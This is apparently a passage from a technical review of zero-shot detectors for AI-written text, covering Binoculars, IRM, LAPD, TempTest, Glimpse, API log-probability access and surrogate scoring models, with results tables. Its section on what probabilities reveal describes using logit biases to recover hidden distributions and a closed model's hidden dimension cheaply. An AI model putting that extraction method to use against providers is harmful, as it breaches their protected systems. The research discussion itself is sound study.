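Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on creative writing, news and student essays. Each set contained human texts and counterparts written by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Falcon models computed all the probabilities.

| Statistic | Creative writing | News | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
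| Cross-perplexity alone | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Binoculars | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Perplexity alone had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all three, so most of the improvement would have been invisible in that measure.

The data could not establish a false-positive rate as low as one in 10,000. The news set had 2,500 human texts, so a detector could meet that limit only by flagging none of them, and even then a true rate of one in 1,000 would have been plausible. Hans and colleagues added news and medical texts that Llama 2 and Falcon-7B had continued from the first 50 tokens. Across all nine combinations of data set and generating model, the Falcon pair's recall at that limit ranged from 23% to 100%, though its AUROC never fell below 0.99.

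Results on GPT-4 also varied. Binoculars detected 90% of the GPT-4 answers in an existing collection called Open Orca. But when Hans and colleagues sent prompts from the same collection to GPT-4 in March 2024, Binoculars detected only 42% of the 129 new answers. It detected 97% of the 129 answers that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote.

Text that a model has memorised can also score low, even if a person wrote it. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of 11 famous human texts fell on the machine side of the threshold. Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" fell on the human side with a score of 0.92, even though its log-perplexity was only 1.12.

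### The ratio of a tuned model to its base model

Binoculars averages over tokens that the base model might have produced. A simpler comparison looks only at the tokens in the text and asks the two models how probable each one is:

$$r(x)=\sum_j\log\frac{p(x_j\mid x_{<j})}{b(x_j\mid x_{<j})}=\log p(x)-\log b(x)$$

A high value suggests machine-written text. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, call this method IRM, short for "implicit reward model". In the preference-alignment formula that Tan and colleagues used, the ideal tuned model reweights the base model by a reward $R$, so $\log p-\log b$ equals $R/\beta$ minus a constant. The two models therefore define a reward model together, and a detector can use it without training one.

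An earlier detector, *ReMoDetect* (2024), did require training. It fine-tuned an existing reward model to give model-written answers even higher scores than human ones.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Imprint*, extend the derivation to instruction tuning. They treat this stage as another reweighting, by $\exp(V)$, where $V$ stands for qualities such as following instructions and formatting the answer well. Preference alignment then reweights the result by $\exp(R/\beta)$. Adding the two logarithms gives

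$$\log p(x)-\log b(x)=V(x)+\frac{R(x)}{\beta}-C$$

where $C$ is a constant. The base model's probability has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the ratio contains only what tuning changed.

#### What the subtraction removes

An invented example shows the effect on single tokens. The last column multiplies the log-ratio by the token's surprisal under the tuned model, a weighting that Wu and colleagues add.

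| Token | Base model | Tuned model | Log-ratio | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name of a rare chemical | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| "Additionally" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 2.23 |
| "kinda" | 0.01 | 0.002 | −1.61 | −10.0 |

The chemical's name has a surprise of 6.9, which would make a text look human-written to a perplexity detector. The name does not affect the log-ratio, because tuning did not change its probability.

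Wu and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. On news, log-likelihood reached an AUROC of about 0.70 under either model, while the difference between the two log-likelihoods reached 0.97. On stories, the gain was smaller, from 0.89 for log-likelihood under the base model to 0.93 for the difference.

The derivation has limits as a theory of detection. It describes an ideal result of tuning, and its rewards apply to answers to particular prompts, but the detector does not have the prompts. It also concerns only one pair of models, so it does not guarantee that text from another company's chatbot will have a high reward under Llama's tuning. The reward is also not simply a measure of how much people like a text. Liu and colleagues tried two ready-made reward models that predicted human preferences well, and both were poor detectors.

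#### Results for IRM

Liu and colleagues tested IRM on DetectRL, a benchmark with text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and its tuned version, IRM averaged an AUROC of 0.97 across the four models. Binoculars reached 0.92 with the same pair, and log-likelihood reached 0.80 with the tuned model.

The choice of model pair made a large difference. IRM's AUROC fell to 0.87 with Gemma 2 2B and to 0.75 with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The older Qwen2 1.5B had reached 0.90, so newer models were not better, possibly because newer base models have seen more chatbot text in pretraining. They would then already give that style a high probability, and tuning would raise it less. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

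IRM also adds up the log-ratios instead of averaging them, so its best threshold changes roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A threshold chosen on 170-word passages may be wrong for a full essay.

#### LAPD, the weighted version

Wu and colleagues call the plain log-ratio the raw alignment imprint. Their main detector, LAPD (log-likelihood alignment preference discrepancy), weights each log-ratio as shown in the last column of the table. Like Fast-DetectGPT, it then subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation, using alternative tokens from the base model.

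The paper presents the weighting as a way to reduce noise at positions where many tokens are plausible. The formula seems to do the opposite, because improbable tokens get the largest weights. In the invented example, "kinda" gets more than four times the weight of "Additionally". The paper's breakdown suggests that standardisation matters more than weighting. On news, weighting left the AUROC at about 0.96, and standardising the weighted score raised it to 0.99.

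The next table gives average AUROCs for five benchmark settings with mostly older generating models, then for text from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Statistic | Five benchmark settings | Three later chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Plain log-ratio | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| LAPD | 0.92 | 0.99 |

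This comparison favours LAPD, because LAPD and the plain log-ratio used the Llama 2 pair while the other detectors used Falcon models. When Wu and colleagues ran LAPD with the Falcon pair, its average on the three kinds of text in the last column fell to 0.89, below the 0.97 that Binoculars reached with Falcon. The plain log-ratio did worse than log-likelihood on two of the benchmarks, scoring 0.70 against 0.78 on M4 and 0.87 against 0.89 on RealDet.

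Wu and colleagues prove that a standardised log-ratio does at least as well as Fast-DetectGPT on long texts, assuming, among other things, that the base model gives human and machine tokens the same log-probability on average. Their experiments cast doubt on this assumption, because the base model's log-likelihood alone had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.89. When machine text is more probable under both models, subtracting one log-likelihood from the other discards some of the evidence.

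### TempTest and the traces of decoding

Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025), in *TempTest*, look for a side effect of the temperature setting. At a temperature $\tau$ below 1, the adjusted next-token probabilities add up to less than 1 until the program divides them by their sum, $Z_j$:

$$q_\tau(v\mid x_{<j})=\frac{p(v\mid x_{<j})^{1/\tau}}{Z_j},\qquad Z_j=\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<j})^{1/\tau}$$

Here $p$ is the model's ordinary distribution. The divisor $Z_j$ is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain and much smaller where many tokens are plausible. If the program rescaled the probabilities of whole texts, it would use one divisor for all of them, and equally probable texts would stay equally probable. Rescaling at each position breaks this equality. Kempton and colleagues call the effect local normalisation distortion.

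Suppose texts A and B are each 50 tokens long, and every token has a probability of 0.6. The two texts have the same log-likelihood. At each position, the alternatives have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 in A, while B has a single alternative at 0.4. Sampling at temperature $\tau=0.5$ squares these probabilities and divides each square by the sum of the squares, which is 0.46 for A and 0.52 for B. This raises the chosen token's probability to 0.78 in A and 0.69 in B, making text A about 460 times as probable as text B.

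The TempTest score combines the divisors with the log-likelihood:

$$T(x)=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_j\log Z_j-\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}-1\Big)\log p(x)\Big]$$

This is a log-likelihood ratio averaged per token, where the ratio is the text's probability under pure sampling divided by its probability at temperature $\tau$. In the example, A scores −0.27 and B scores −0.14. In theory, pure samples should score above zero on average and temperature samples below it, so zero can serve as the threshold.

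The theory does not cover human writing. Kempton and colleagues assume that people do not choose words in a way that resembles temperature sampling, so human text should look more like a pure sample. They have only experimental evidence for this.

#### Results for temperature, top-k and top-p

One evaluation of TempTest used 50-token passages that five base models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 8B, had written at a temperature of 0.8. When each model scored its own text, TempTest had a mean AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.936 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.813 for log-likelihood. TempTest's lead over Fast-DetectGPT was largest on text from Llama 3.1 8B, where they scored 0.89 and 0.86. When four older models scored the Llama text instead, TempTest averaged 0.815 and Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.809.

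On text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, TempTest and Fast-DetectGPT both scored 0.79 with GPT-Neo 2.7B as the scoring model. With Llama 3.1 8B, TempTest scored 0.69 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.65. Guessing the temperature slightly wrong made little difference.

Top-k sampling leaves a similar trace, because the program divides each kept token's probability by the combined probability of the $k$ tokens it kept. A long run of top-50 tokens is not enough to identify it, since 61 of 500 human stories contained a run of at least 30. Kempton and colleagues therefore measured the average probability held by the top 50 tokens during each run. A low share points to top-k sampling, because pure sampling would then be less likely to stay within the top 50. This test separated human runs from machine runs with an AUROC of 0.695. Top-p sampling keeps a set whose combined probability is always close to $p$, so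 the divisor hardly varies, and they got no useful results for it.

Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text using Temperature Sensitivity*, also use temperature, but vary it during detection and track how the predicted distributions change. They argue that this can reveal differences between human and machine texts whose entropy under a surrogate model is nearly the same.

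### What the methods assume about the generating model

Binoculars can be used without knowing which model wrote a text, but it relies on the assumption that the model favours tokens that are probable under the scoring pair. Pure samples from a base model break this assumption, and Binoculars had AUROCs below 0.5 on them in the DMAP experiments. It can also fail in languages that the scoring models handle badly. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars missed much of the machine text in languages such as Urdu, and they suspect that the cause is Falcon's weakness in those languages.

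IRM and LAPD assume that the generating model was tuned, and that its tuning favoured the same kinds of wording as the scoring pair's. They should therefore be better than TempTest at detecting text from a chatbot that samples at a temperature of 1. But a pure sample from the pair's base model has an expected log-ratio of $-\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,p)$ per token, which is negative, so it would look human. Text from a chatbot trained to write casually might also go undetected if the scoring pair's tuning favoured formal prose.

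TempTest makes no assumption about tuning, so it works on base models if they were sampled at a low temperature. Kempton and colleagues name a change in common decoding practices as the main threat to it. Its likelihood ratio is exact only when the generating model does the scoring, because a surrogate has different divisors. A tuned model's overconfidence resembles a low temperature, so TempTest might still catch a chatbot's pure samples when a base model scores them. Kempton and colleagues did not test this, since they ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.8.

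Log-likelihood can give different results even for two models from the same developer. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested it on text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, using Falcon-7B as the scoring model. The AUROC was 0.78 for the larger model and 0.03 for the smaller one, because the smaller model's text was almost always less probable than human writing.

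## What a detector must read from a model, and what APIs return

Nearly all the scores described so far are calculated from the probabilities that a scoring model gives to a text. Anyone with a suitable computer can obtain these probabilities from an open model. The companies behind the best-known chatbots run their models on their own servers, and customers' programs reach them through an API (application programming interface), which accepts requests and returns replies. A detector can use such a model only if the replies include the information it needs.

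### Why samples cannot replace probabilities

A text does not show what probabilities a model gave its words. "She opened the door and saw a heron" reads the same whether a model gave "heron" a probability of 0.02 or 0.2.

Someone with text-only access cannot practically estimate the probability of a long text by counting how often the model produces it. A 300-token text with a perplexity of 10, for example, has a probability of $10^{-300}$. A program that had generated a billion texts a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than $10^{27}$ texts, so it would almost certainly never have produced this one.

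Counting one token at a time is more realistic. The user gives the model the beginning of the text, asks for the next token many times, and counts how often the actual one appears. If the token has probability $p$, the relative standard error after $N$ draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

For a token with a probability of 0.01, reducing this error to 10% takes 9,900 draws. The user must repeat the sampling at every position, so 300 such tokens would take about 3 million draws. A token with a probability of 0.5 needs only 100 draws, but one with a probability of 0.00001 needs about 10 million.

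A detector can tolerate larger errors at single positions, because they partly cancel in the average. Rare tokens are still a problem, because a token with a probability of 0.001 fails to appear in 100 draws about nine times out of ten, which gives an estimated probability of zero and an undefined logarithm. The user could instead keep drawing until the token appears. If it first appears on draw $K$, then $-(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{K-1})$ is an unbiased estimate of $\log p$. This takes $1/p$ draws on average, or 67 for the five words "door and saw a heron" but 100,000 for "theodolite" alone. If the text is a pure sample from the model, the expected number of draws per position equals the size of the vocabulary, because a token $v$ occurs with probability $p(v)$ and then takes an average of $1/p(v)$ draws to find.

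Decoding settings can make it impossible to estimate a token's probability by repeated sampling. If the service applies a top-p cut-off, tokens beyond it never appear, however many samples the user takes. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user recalled that OpenAI's newer models had rejected any top-p setting other than 0.98.

### What each level of access allows

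| What the API returns | What a detector can compute for a given text |
|---|---|
| The full distribution at every position of a supplied text | Log-likelihood, log-rank, LRR, entropy, Fast-DetectGPT, TempTest; Binoculars if two such models share a tokeniser |
| One log-probability for each token of a supplied text | Log-likelihood, perplexity, burstiness, Lastde, SpecDetect; DetectGPT by also scoring the variants |
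| The same, plus the few most probable tokens at each position | All of the previous row, and estimates of entropy, log-rank and Fast-DetectGPT |
| The few most probable tokens at each position of newly generated text | Nothing directly |
| Text only | None of these statistics |

Log-likelihood needs only each token's probability, but log-rank, entropy and Fast-DetectGPT also depend on how the model divided the remaining probability. In the heron example, "saw" has a probability of 0.1 and a surprise of 2.30. If a single other word has the remaining 0.9, the entropy is 0.33, and Fast-DetectGPT counts "saw" as evidence of a human writer. If nine other words have 0.1 each, the entropy is also 2.30, and "saw" is no evidence either way. Even without the other probabilities, we know "saw" is in the top 10, because a token with probability $p$ cannot rank lower than $1/p$.

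A user can still score a supplied text with an API that gives probabilities only for new tokens, but it is slow. The user sends the first token and asks for one more, then sends the first two and asks again, and so on. A 300-token text takes about 300 requests, and the model processes about 45,000 tokens in total. If the API lists the 20 most probable candidates and the actual token is among them, the user gets its probability. Otherwise the user learns only that the token's probability is no higher than the twentieth candidate's, which is a problem because improbable tokens affect the log-likelihood most.

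Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, describe a way round this limit. Before turning its scores into probabilities, a model gives every token a raw score called a logit. Some APIs let the user add a bias $\beta$ to the logit of a chosen token, which lifts it into the list. If $p'$ stands for the probabilities after this change and $t$ is the most probable token without it, the original probability of token $i$ is

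$$p_i=p_t\cdot\frac{p'_i}{p'_t}\cdot e^{-\beta}$$

Suppose an API returns only the top two words after "So long and thanks for", which are "all" at 0.44 and "the" at 0.33. Adding 5 to the logit of "that" changes the top two to "that" at 0.928 and "all" at 0.0344. The formula gives the true probability of "that" as $0.44\times(0.928/0.0344)\times e^{-5}$, or 0.08.

A provider can block this method by leaving the bias out of the probabilities it reports. Chat APIs are also a problem because the model writes a new message instead of continuing the passage. If it is asked to "continue this text", its probabilities are for a reply to that request. Asking it to repeat the passage doesn't help either, because almost every token of a copy is predictable, no matter who wrote the original.

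### What OpenAI's APIs have returned

OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 could score supplied text, which the DetectGPT tests required. OpenAI's *Create completion* still describes such requests. The "echo" option returns the user's text along with the reply, and another option adds the log-probability of each token and of up to five of the most probable candidates.

Google's PaLM 2 interface once returned probabilities for input tokens, according to *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which says the interfaces for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did too. The researchers also tested text from Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but used neither model for scoring. They note that some closed models have no suitable interface.

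OpenAI has since moved its customers to other endpoints, the addresses where an API accepts different kinds of request. The completions endpoint received its final update in July 2023, and its reference lists only three models: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* gives 28 September 2026 as the planned shutdown date for all three. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gives 23 October for customers' fine-tuned versions of davinci-002 and babbage-002. If these shutdowns went ahead, none of the models listed for the completions endpoint can still score text supplied by customers.

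The newer endpoints return probabilities only for text the model generates. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns the log-probability of each output token, with up to 20 of the most probable candidates at each position. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for the endpoint the company now recommends, describes a similar option.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before answering, return even less. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove every log-probability option from a request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two return no log-probabilities.

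Even documented options have not always worked. Participants in the forum thread tested several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for its own tokens and for up to five candidates. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for the chosen token, but requests for two or more candidates failed with a server error. A later test obtained 20 candidates from GPT-5.4 but still failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

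### What probabilities reveal about a model

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per probability, the full distribution for one position takes 400 kilobytes, and the distributions for a 300-token text take 120 megabytes. Finlayson and colleagues think this size is probably why most APIs do not return full distributions, but they suggest that providers may also want to prevent misuse, because the distributions contain information about how a provider built its model.

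In most language models, the last step multiplies a list of $d$ numbers, which summarises the text so far, by a fixed matrix with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\ell=Wh,\qquad h\in\mathbb{R}^d,\quad W\in\mathbb{R}^{V\times d}$$

The result $\ell$ contains the logits. Whatever the prompt, they lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions. Since $d$ is usually a few thousand and $V$ may be 100,000, the logits can't take arbitrary values.

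For example, a model with three tokens and $d=1$ might have the single column 2, 1, −1 as its matrix. A prompt that gives $h=1$ then produces logits of 2, 1 and −1, and one that gives $h=0.5$ produces 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits, so the gap between the second and third tokens' log-probabilities is always twice the gap between the first and second. An outsider who found the same ratio for every prompt could work out that $d$ is 1.

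For a real model, the outsider collects many distributions and counts how many independent directions they span. Finlayson and colleagues did this with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated $d$ at about 4,096, which OpenAI had not published. They put the cost of such an attack at under $1,000. The API returned only a few probabilities per request, so they had to use logit biases to recover the rest. They estimated that recovering one full distribution from such a model takes 25,000 requests, or 133,000 if the API varies among four slightly different answers to the same request.

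The space that the outputs occupy also works as a signature that can show which model a company is really running behind an API and whether the company has changed it. Finlayson and colleagues consider this a benefit because customers could detect unannounced updates, and they encourage providers to leave the information accessible.

Providers have more reason to worry about copying. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, and the existing model's full distributions are more informative than its text. Text in which "all" follows "thanks for" gives the new model one acceptable word. The distribution also shows that "the" was nearly as likely and that "that" was possible but unlikely. Finlayson and colleagues also cite earlier work that reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's output probabilities.

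A detector needs much less information from the model than any of these attacks. But returning only one log-probability per token would not prevent them, because a user could submit the same opening 100,000 times, changing the last token each time, and assemble the full distribution. Returning a single score for a whole text, as Bao and colleagues proposed for Fast-DetectGPT, reveals less per request.

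### Glimpse

Glimpse (Bao et al., ICLR 2025) lets Fast-DetectGPT run on a closed model whose API scores supplied text but returns only the few most probable tokens at each position. Entropy and the other averages in Fast-DetectGPT's formula can be computed from a list of probabilities without knowing which token each one belongs to, so Glimpse only has to estimate how the remaining probability is divided among the lower ranks.

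Let $p_1,\dots,p_K$ be the probabilities that the API reveals, with $K=5$ by default, and let $p_{\text{rest}}$ be what remains. Bao and colleagues tried three ways of filling in the ranks after $K$:

- The *geometric* estimator makes each probability a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the one before it, so $p(k)=p_K\lambda^{k-K}$. The tail has to add up to $p_{\text{rest}}$, which gives $\lambda\approx p_{\text{rest}}/(p_K+p_{\text{rest}})$.
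- The *Zipfian* estimator uses the slower decline typical of word frequencies, $p(k)=p_K\big(\beta/(k-K+\beta)\big)^{\alpha}$. Here $\beta$ is a shape parameter, not a logit bias. The program picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the total is about right and both stay near their usual values for English, 1 and 2.7.
- A small neural network takes the logarithms of the top probabilities and predicts how to divide the rest. Bao and colleagues trained it on the full distributions of the open model GPT-Neo 2.7B.

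#### A worked example

In an example from the paper, the text begins with "President", and the three most probable next tokens are "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. The remaining probability is 0.28, so $\lambda=0.28/0.39$, or about 0.72. The geometric estimator gives the next four ranks probabilities of 0.079, 0.057, 0.041 and 0.029.

The three known tokens contribute 0.95 to the entropy and the estimated tail adds another 0.95, so the expected surprise is 1.90. If the actual next token is "Joe", its surprise is 0.99, which is 0.91 below the expected surprise and therefore counts as evidence that a machine wrote the text. Without the tail, the expected surprise would be 0.95, and "Joe" would look slightly more surprising than average. The estimated list also gives approximate ranks. A token with a probability of 0.03 is closest to the seventh entry, so Glimpse assigns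 it rank 7.

#### Results

Bao and colleagues tested news, stories and medical answers, with 150 human texts of each kind and 150 of each kind from each generating model. The table gives AUROCs for all three kinds together, using the geometric estimator where one is needed. Babbage and Davinci are the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002. The last column also includes Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Detector and scoring model | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mean |
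|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, GPT-3.5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-J and GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, Babbage | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, Davinci | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

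Using GPT-3.5 instead of the two open models roughly halved the gap to a perfect AUROC. Bao and colleagues conclude that advanced models may be the best detectors of their own output. The table supports this for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 detected Gemini's text better than GPT-4 did, so detection must depend on more than the scoring model's resemblance to the generating model.

Estimating the tail improved detection, though its exact shape mattered little. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, setting every unknown probability to zero lowered the average AUROC from 0.963 to 0.931. Bao and colleagues also compared the estimates with GPT-Neo's true distributions and found that the neural network was the most accurate estimator and the geometric estimator the least. The geometric estimator still detected machine text about as well or better.

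The advantage extended to other languages. On pooled ChatGPT text in Chinese, Russian, Urdu, Indonesian, Arabic and Bulgarian, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.98 with GPT-3.5 and 0.89 with the open models. Russian was the hardest, at 0.86 with GPT-3.5.

Bao and colleagues also compare detectors at false-positive rates below 0.1%, where Babbage did best. With 450 human texts, one false alarm gives a rate of 0.2%, so this comparison depends on the few highest-scoring human texts.

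Most of the closed models that Glimpse used for scoring have reached the end of their service. Bao and colleagues ran them on Microsoft's Azure platform. Microsoft has classed Babbage and Davinci as legacy models since January 2025 and planned to retire the later of the two GPT-3.5 versions in November 2025. OpenAI lists an October 2026 shutdown date for the corresponding GPT-4 preview. Glimpse could complete the distributions that newer chat APIs return, but those distributions describe the model's new output, not the text being examined.

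### The missing prompt

Even full access to the generating model does not reproduce the probabilities it used while writing, because a detector normally lacks the prompt. If $c$ is the prompt, leaving it out lowers the average log-likelihood by

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_j\mid c,x_{<j})}{p(x_j\mid x_{<j})}$$

The size of the loss depends on how much of the text the prompt determines. In the earlier heron story, the prompt might raise the probability of the first "heron" from 0.02 to 0.3. That adds 2.7 to the total log-likelihood, or 0.009 per token in a 300-token story, and the prompt adds little after that because the story itself already shows the subject. A request to summarise an article determines more of the text, because the article contains names, figures and phrases that the summary will use throughout.

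*The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* tested summaries. Llama 2 7B Chat received news texts with a request to summarise them, and wrote up to 200 tokens for each. The human side consisted of 200 samples from the XSum news dataset. GPT-2 XL did the scoring, except that Binoculars used the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small model called Phi-1.5. The study calls detection with the prompt "white-box" and detection without it "black-box", although the scoring model is the same in both. It reports these AUROCs:

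| Detector | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| Log-rank | 0.485 | 0.999 |
| LRR | 0.532 | 0.995 |
| DetectGPT | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

The strong results in the last column are unreliable because only the machine texts had their prompts placed before them. Each prompt contained the article being summarised, which would make a human-written summary more probable too. The detectors may have separated texts with a source article from texts without one, rather than machine texts from human ones. A fairer test would put the same article before both a human summary and a machine summary. A teacher who sets a summary exercise could do this, since every student summarises the same article.

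The figures for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars fit this explanation. These two detectors gained the least from the prompt, and both correct for the expected surprise, which also falls when the model can see the article. Log-likelihood has no such correction, so it benefits fully from the added predictability. The same correction would explain why, without the prompt, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did much better than log-likelihood. The study instead credits the large number of alternatives that Fast-DetectGPT samples, but a large number was not necessary in its tests, where ten sampled versions of each text gave an AUROC of 0.821 and 10,000 gave 0.819. DetectGPT's poor result without the prompt may be partly due to its set-up, which used only five variants per text.

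A detector can use a general prompt in place of the missing one. Bao and colleagues placed an instruction before each text they scored with Glimpse. In the simplest version, they asked the model to act as an author and finish an article. The choice of instruction affected detection most when they scored with GPT-4 and least with Babbage and Davinci. This makes sense because instruction tuning trains a model to adapt its output to a user's request.

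A detector that recovered the user's request would still lack other text that may have shaped a chatbot's answer, such as instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier messages and web pages the chatbot looked up. A reasoning model's answer also depends on the intermediate text it generates first. If that text contains a draft of the answer, the model may have assigned the final wording a probability close to 1, while a detector given only the answer may assign it a much lower one. OpenAI offers developers these reasoning tokens in encrypted form so that they can pass them back to the model in a later request, but a detector cannot read them.

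## Scoring with another model when the generator is unknown

When a detector cannot access the generating model's probabilities, or the model is unknown, it can score the text with a surrogate, usually an open model run on the user's own computer. Bao and colleagues designed Fast-DetectGPT's surrogate setting on the assumption that language models share characteristic features because they all learn from vast amounts of human writing. Two models trained on much the same web pages will both give "forward" a high probability after "I look", but the exact probabilities may differ, and the detector's score depends on them.

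### How mismatch changes the gap

The gap in log-likelihood between machine and human text can be rearranged as

$$\text{gap}=H(h)-H(m)+\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,s)-\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,s)$$

The two entropies don't depend on the scoring model, so the choice of surrogate affects only the two divergences. The comparison below uses two invented surrogates. The human text comes from the first human source in the three-token example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the machine text is sampled at temperature 0.5 from the model in that example.

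| Scoring model | Its probabilities | Surprise of human text | Surprise of machine text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating model | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Mild mismatch | 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Strong mismatch | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.42 | −0.17 |

Scoring with the strongly mismatched surrogate instead of the generating model raises $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,s)$ from 0.09 to 0.83 but $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,s)$ only from 0.05 to 0.22, so the signal reverses. Falcon-7B gives opposite results on OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which shows that reversals also happen in practice.

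The formula also shows that a surrogate doesn't have to reproduce the generating model's probabilities, as long as it is about equally wrong about machine and human text. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) similarly argues that a surrogate only has to measure how well a competent language model predicts the tokens. Its detector used Qwen2-0.5B to score text from six models, and its AUROC was only 3 to 7 points lower for closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 than for open ones. This comparison can't show how much using a surrogate lowers AUROC, however, because Qwen2-0.5B was a surrogate for the open models too. The detector was also trained and used the meaning of the text as well as its probabilities.

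### Early tests

Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on 200 samples each of news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. They used GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J as generating and scoring models, in all nine pairings. Detection was best when the same model generated and scored the text. Averaged over the three generating models, detection worked better with GPT-2 or GPT-Neo as the scorer than with GPT-J, the largest of the three.

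Bao and colleagues used GPT-Neo-2.7B to score text from five base models, with GPT-J supplying the alternative tokens for Fast-DetectGPT. Their reported averages slightly overstate how well this works, because GPT-Neo was also one of the five generating models. When its texts are excluded, scoring with GPT-Neo instead of the generating model lowers the average AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85 for DetectGPT and from 0.99 to 0.96 for Fast-DetectGPT. They chose GPT-Neo because it worked better than GPT-2 and GPT-J, a comparison that requires texts of known origin.

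With the same two surrogates, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.96 on ChatGPT text and 0.91 on GPT-4 text, while log-likelihood under GPT-Neo averaged 0.94 and 0.82. On stories, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's texts at a 1% false-positive rate. For GPT-4, Bao and colleagues report 89% recall, but at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. They say it is unclear which surrogate is best, and suggest that a model's size, the breadth of its training data and how long it was trained may all matter.

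### Are smaller scoring models better?

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, ran a much larger version of the pairing experiment, with 23 scoring models of 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters and text from 16 generating models. Each generating model continued the first 20 tokens of Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. With DetectGPT's curvature test, OPT had a mean AUROC of 0.92 at 125 million parameters and 0.54 at 6.7 billion.

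The advantage is less general than the title suggests. The next table compares the two OPT models under the curvature test and plain log-likelihood, listing the larger scorer first in each pair.

| Generating model | Curvature: OPT-6.7B / OPT-125M | Log-likelihood: OPT-6.7B / OPT-125M |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| ChatGPT | 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| GPT-3 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
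| OPT-6.7B | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| OPT-125M | 0.33 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.99 |

For chatbot text, scoring with the small model improves detection with the curvature test but makes no difference to detection with log-likelihood. Most of the small model's advantage under log-likelihood comes from text generated by small models, which few people now need to detect.

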